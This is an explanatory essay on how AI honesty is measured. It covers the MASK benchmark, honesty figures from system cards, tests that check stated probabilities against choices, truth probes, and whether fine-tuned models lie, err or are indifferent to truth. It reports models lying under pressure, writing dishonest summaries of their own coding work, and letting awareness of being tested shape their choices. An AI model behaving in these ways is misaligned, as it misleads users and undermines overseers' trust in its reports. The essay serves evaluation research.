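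In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Ren and colleagues infer that differences in honesty come largely from design decisions and fine-tuning.

Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic included MASK in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives the model's score as 95.4%, the same as the best earlier Claude models. The forum post *smarter models lie less* argues that more capable models now do better on MASK, but that the benchmark is becoming saturated.

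The post also objects that the score rewards evasion. A model that lies in 5 examples out of 100 scores 95% whether it tells the truth in the other 95 or dodges 60 of them and tells the truth in 35. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators replied that evasion is not a lie of commission, and that leaving out the cases without a belief gives similar results. Scores for newer models call for extra caution. Scale Labs, part of the company that helped to build MASK, says people wrote the prompts to catch particular models from 2024.

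### Honesty in recent system cards

Developers now publish several other measures of honesty, though some are closer to measures of truthfulness. *Honesty & Hallucinations* puts Claude Mythos Preview's honesty rate on questions with false premises at 80.0%, up from 76.0% for Opus 4.6. Its rate on a test of whether models invent capabilities they lack was 84.8%, up from 61.8% for the best earlier model. Earlier models often made up the output of a tool they didn't have, while Mythos Preview said the tool was missing and offered an alternative.

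Models' reports of their own conduct have improved most. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a review of a later system card, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Models' judgements of the quality of their own ideas are still unreliable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, in a biology exercise, Mythos 5.2 was poorly calibrated about novelty and overrated minor variations on existing work.

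All these results may depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity indicated that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

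### When the belief is another utterance

MASK treats what a model says in a neutral setting as its belief. This is reasonable for statements about the poverty rate, because nobody suspects that fine-tuning has changed what "poverty rate" means. It works less well for self-reports, since the same training shaped both answers the test compares.

Suppose a researcher adapts MASK to the claim "I'm confident in this answer". In the pressure prompt, an anxious customer wants reassurance, and in the neutral prompt, the researcher simply asks whether the model is confident. If preference fine-tuning has taught the model to claim confidence in everything it says, it will claim confidence both times, and the test will record no lie, however doubtful the answers are. The test would also miss a shift of scale, because comparing a model's statements with one another can reveal a difference between two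 settings but not a change that affects both.

The test can also count something as a lie when it isn't one. The standard for "I'm confident" can rise with the stakes, as it does for "know", so a model could use the phrase when the stakes are low and withhold it when they are high without contradicting itself. Some of MASK's prompts also have the model write on someone else's behalf, for example by drafting a press statement. On Butlin and Viebahn's account of proxy assertion, a false press statement could be the company's assertion, in which case the model would have helped the company lie without lying itself.

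Ren and colleagues defend their method mainly by appealing to consistency. They credit a model with a belief only when its answers agree, and larger models pass this check more often. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Indirect questions like this make it harder for a model to pass by repeating a stock phrase. Similarly, a model that is confident in an answer should give a low estimate of its chance of error and say it has little need to look the answer up. But training could have shifted all of these replies together.

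As a further check, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its statement had been true. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This is useful evidence about the poverty rate, but these answers are also statements by the same model.

One type of MASK example avoids the problem. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that some prompts privately give the model the relevant facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. The researchers know what they told the model, so they don't need to ask what it believes. Researchers can similarly check a model's reports of its conduct against logs. To test reports of confidence, they could tell a model that it has answered 40% of similar questions correctly and see whether it still says "I'm confident". If it does, the reason can't be that it lacked the figure, though it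 might not have believed it.

### Checking reports against choices

Testing behaviour relies less on the meaning of words. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In separate conversations, they asked the same models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each.

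If a stated probability sums up everything the model knows about a patient's chances, the model's diagnosis should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients but diagnoses it in only 20 of them. Of those 20, 12 have the disease, compared with 18 of the other 80. The stated figure is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the disease is far more common among the patients the model diagnosed (60% against 22.5%), so the model used information in its diagnoses that its stated probabilities left out.

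In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choice contained some information about the disease that its stated probability did not. The amount was small for the stronger models. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the others, and several of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not solve the problem, because they did not contain the missing information.

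Yamin and colleagues also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as stated probabilities rose. The choices clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on childhood fever. The other six were borderline.

These tests assume nothing about the model's preferences, so they cannot detect a change only in the scale of its stated probabilities. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease only when it states a probability above 90%. It might be cautious, or its "90%" might mean what other speakers call 75%. It passes the tests in either case, because relabelling the probabilities without changing their order does not affect the results.

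A researcher could try to separate the two by fixing the rewards and penalties. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, with a 3-point penalty for a wrong diagnosis, diagnosing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. If a model is trying to maximise points but waits until it states 90% confidence before diagnosing, it is using an inflated scale. Any test based on choices needs a similar assumption about the model's aims.

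Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests is closer to a failure to falsify a report than to proof that it is true, and they warn that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. They mention that preference optimisation may distort probabilities, but they did not compare models before and after it.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A researcher can also look for a belief in the model's internal activity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes, simple classifiers trained to tell a model's activity on true statements from its activity on false ones. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, then used the probes to score false statements that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's view that a substance called the aether carries light.

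Prompts, biographical examples and SFT all made the models speak in character but did little to change what the probe registered as true. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, SFT moved Llama's scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the SFT version of Llama stood by those beliefs just 14% of the time. SFT had changed Llama's words much more than its apparent beliefs, and an honesty test should detect that kind of gap.

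Deeper character training had a larger effect. It used DPO to favour in-character answers over out-of-character ones, then SFT on the character's descriptions of itself. After this training, Llama defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. The probe scores for those beliefs rose by 0.20 relative to other falsehoods on the same topics, while SFT alone produced no such rise. Because the method combines DPO with other changes, the result doesn't show that DPO was responsible.

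It does show a limit of comparing a model's words with its internal beliefs. If training changes both, the model can repeat a falsehood without contradicting those beliefs, and what began as role-play becomes closer to an error. The researchers found a stronger case in models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. In the misaligned Llama, the scores for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

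Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is, and beliefs that people once held tend to sound plausible. Probe scores were modestly linked to behaviour. Models defended about 27% of statements that scored one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those that scored one below. In Llama, the probe worked in the chat format only when the researchers read it from deeper layers.

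Character training also changed the direction in Llama's activity that separated true statements from false ones, so the researchers retrained the probe for each version. The original probe confirmed that the old falsehoods had moved towards truth, but not that modern facts the character would have rejected had moved away from it, even though the model denied those facts more often. A probe's reading, like a phrase, may therefore mean something different after training.

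### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but sounds absurd. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models, mostly small and medium-sized open ones, understand this connection.

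The models judged whether remarks by a speaker called Robin made sense. Overall, they accepted sentences like Moore's less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make most models accept them more often. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 points without reasoning and 53 points with it. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose far less. The models apparently treated reading words aloud as different from vouching for them.

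However, the models' judgements were inconsistent. Suppose inspections show that a glass walkway is safe, but Robin still believes that it isn't. When the researchers asked what Robin would say, most models ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it is". When the researchers gave the models that sentence and asked what might be going on, many of the same models accepted Robin's situation as an explanation. These inconsistencies became more common when the models reasoned first. Some models also mentioned Moore in most of their reasoning, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that they were applying a rule they had learned about such sentences rather than working out what a speaker in Robin's position would say.

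All of this concerns Robin's assertions, not the models' own. A model could have learned the human rule and still produce "I'm confident" the way Robin reads from the worksheet, because those words suit the occasion. To test this, a researcher could insert "I'm confident it's Canberra, though I'd give it a 40% chance" into a model's own earlier reply and ask the model whether the statement is consistent. An answer of no would suggest that the model interprets the phrase in its ordinary sense, even if it doesn't always use it that way.

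### Lie, error or indifference

Suppose a chatbot says "I'm confident" about a wrong answer. The user is misled in each of the following cases. If the phrase has its ordinary meaning and something in the model marks the answer as doubtful, the statement is dishonest, and it is a lie if the model also aims to make the user believe it. If the model instead represents the answer as right, it has made an honest error, and "I'm confident" may even be true as a report on the model's own state. If the phrase now means that a confident style suits the occasion, it is a true report of something the user didn't ask about.

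DeVilling argues for another possibility, that RLHF rewards the impression of reliability and gives no weight to truth. For example, a chatbot asked when a package will arrive may say "within 3-5 business days" without access to any shipping data. DeVilling compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of it in order to hide it. So although DeVilling calls a tuned model a "polite liar," on this view it isn't lying.

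The claim that truth has no weight is too strong, because raters mark down the errors they notice, and so the reward depends partly on whether answers are right. DeVilling's case is an argument rather than a measurement, but it predicts that an indifferent model will output "I'm confident" as readily for answers it rates low as for those it rates high. The model that Leng and colleagues trained to state "10" for nearly everything comes close to fitting this prediction. Gemma 3 27B does not, because its stated confidence followed an internal evaluation and separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

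A single conversation seldom shows whether a model ignored a fact it already represented. In one of DeVilling's examples, a chatbot gave the exact time in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data, it agreed and apologised. It may have represented that fact all along and ignored it, or it may have agreed only because the user said so.

MASK would not penalise indifference. If a model has no stable view of its own confidence, its neutral answers may be inconsistent, in which case the researchers record no belief and no lie. If the model always claims to be confident, its answers agree, and the researchers again record no lie.

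An invented example shows how much an honesty score can depend on how self-reports are interpreted. A model adds "I'm confident" to 100 answers. It evaluates 70 as probably right, and 55 of these are right. It doubts the other 30, of which 10 are right. When a researcher asks again in a neutral setting, it reports confidence in 98 of the 100.

| What "I'm confident" is taken to mean | What the researcher checks it against | Score |
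|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | The answer key | 65% |
| The model thinks the answer is right | Its internal evaluation | 70% |
| The model thinks the answer is right | What it says in a neutral setting | 98% |
| A confident style suits the occasion | What assistants usually say | 100% |
| Nothing | Nothing | None |

Of the 35 wrong answers, 15 are errors, because the model thought they were right. The other 20 are lies or cases of indifference, and we can't tell which from the table. Even the 70% figure may overstate the model's honesty. If the model would have said "I'm confident" whatever its evaluation was, the 70 matches are a coincidence. A developer who reported 98% honesty and a critic who reported 65% could both have measured this model correctly.

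### What evaluators can do

The most useful step is to run the same questions on checkpoints from before and after preference fine-tuning. Developers of commercial models would have to run this comparison themselves or give evaluators access to the earlier checkpoints.

Developers can also publish a table showing how often answers with a given phrase are right. For example, it might show that answers containing "I'm confident" are right 84% of the time on general knowledge and 61% on law. This helps users whichever theory of meaning is correct. Evaluators should collect the phrases from ordinary answers, without supplying a list in the prompt, and should include the success rate of answers without any such phrase for comparison. With 400 answers per entry, a success rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Developers need to update the table with every new version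 of the model.

Finally, evaluators can measure confidence in several ways on the same questions: the model's wording, a stated percentage, a choice to bet at fixed stakes and, where they have access, a probe. If a tuned model says "I'm confident" about every answer but declines to bet on its weaker ones, it still has doubts that its wording doesn't express. If it bets on every answer too, training may have removed the doubt or may also have changed how the model bets, and a probe could help distinguish these possibilities. Since the model may recognise any of these measures as a test, evaluators should also check its wording in ordinary conversations where the right answer later became known.
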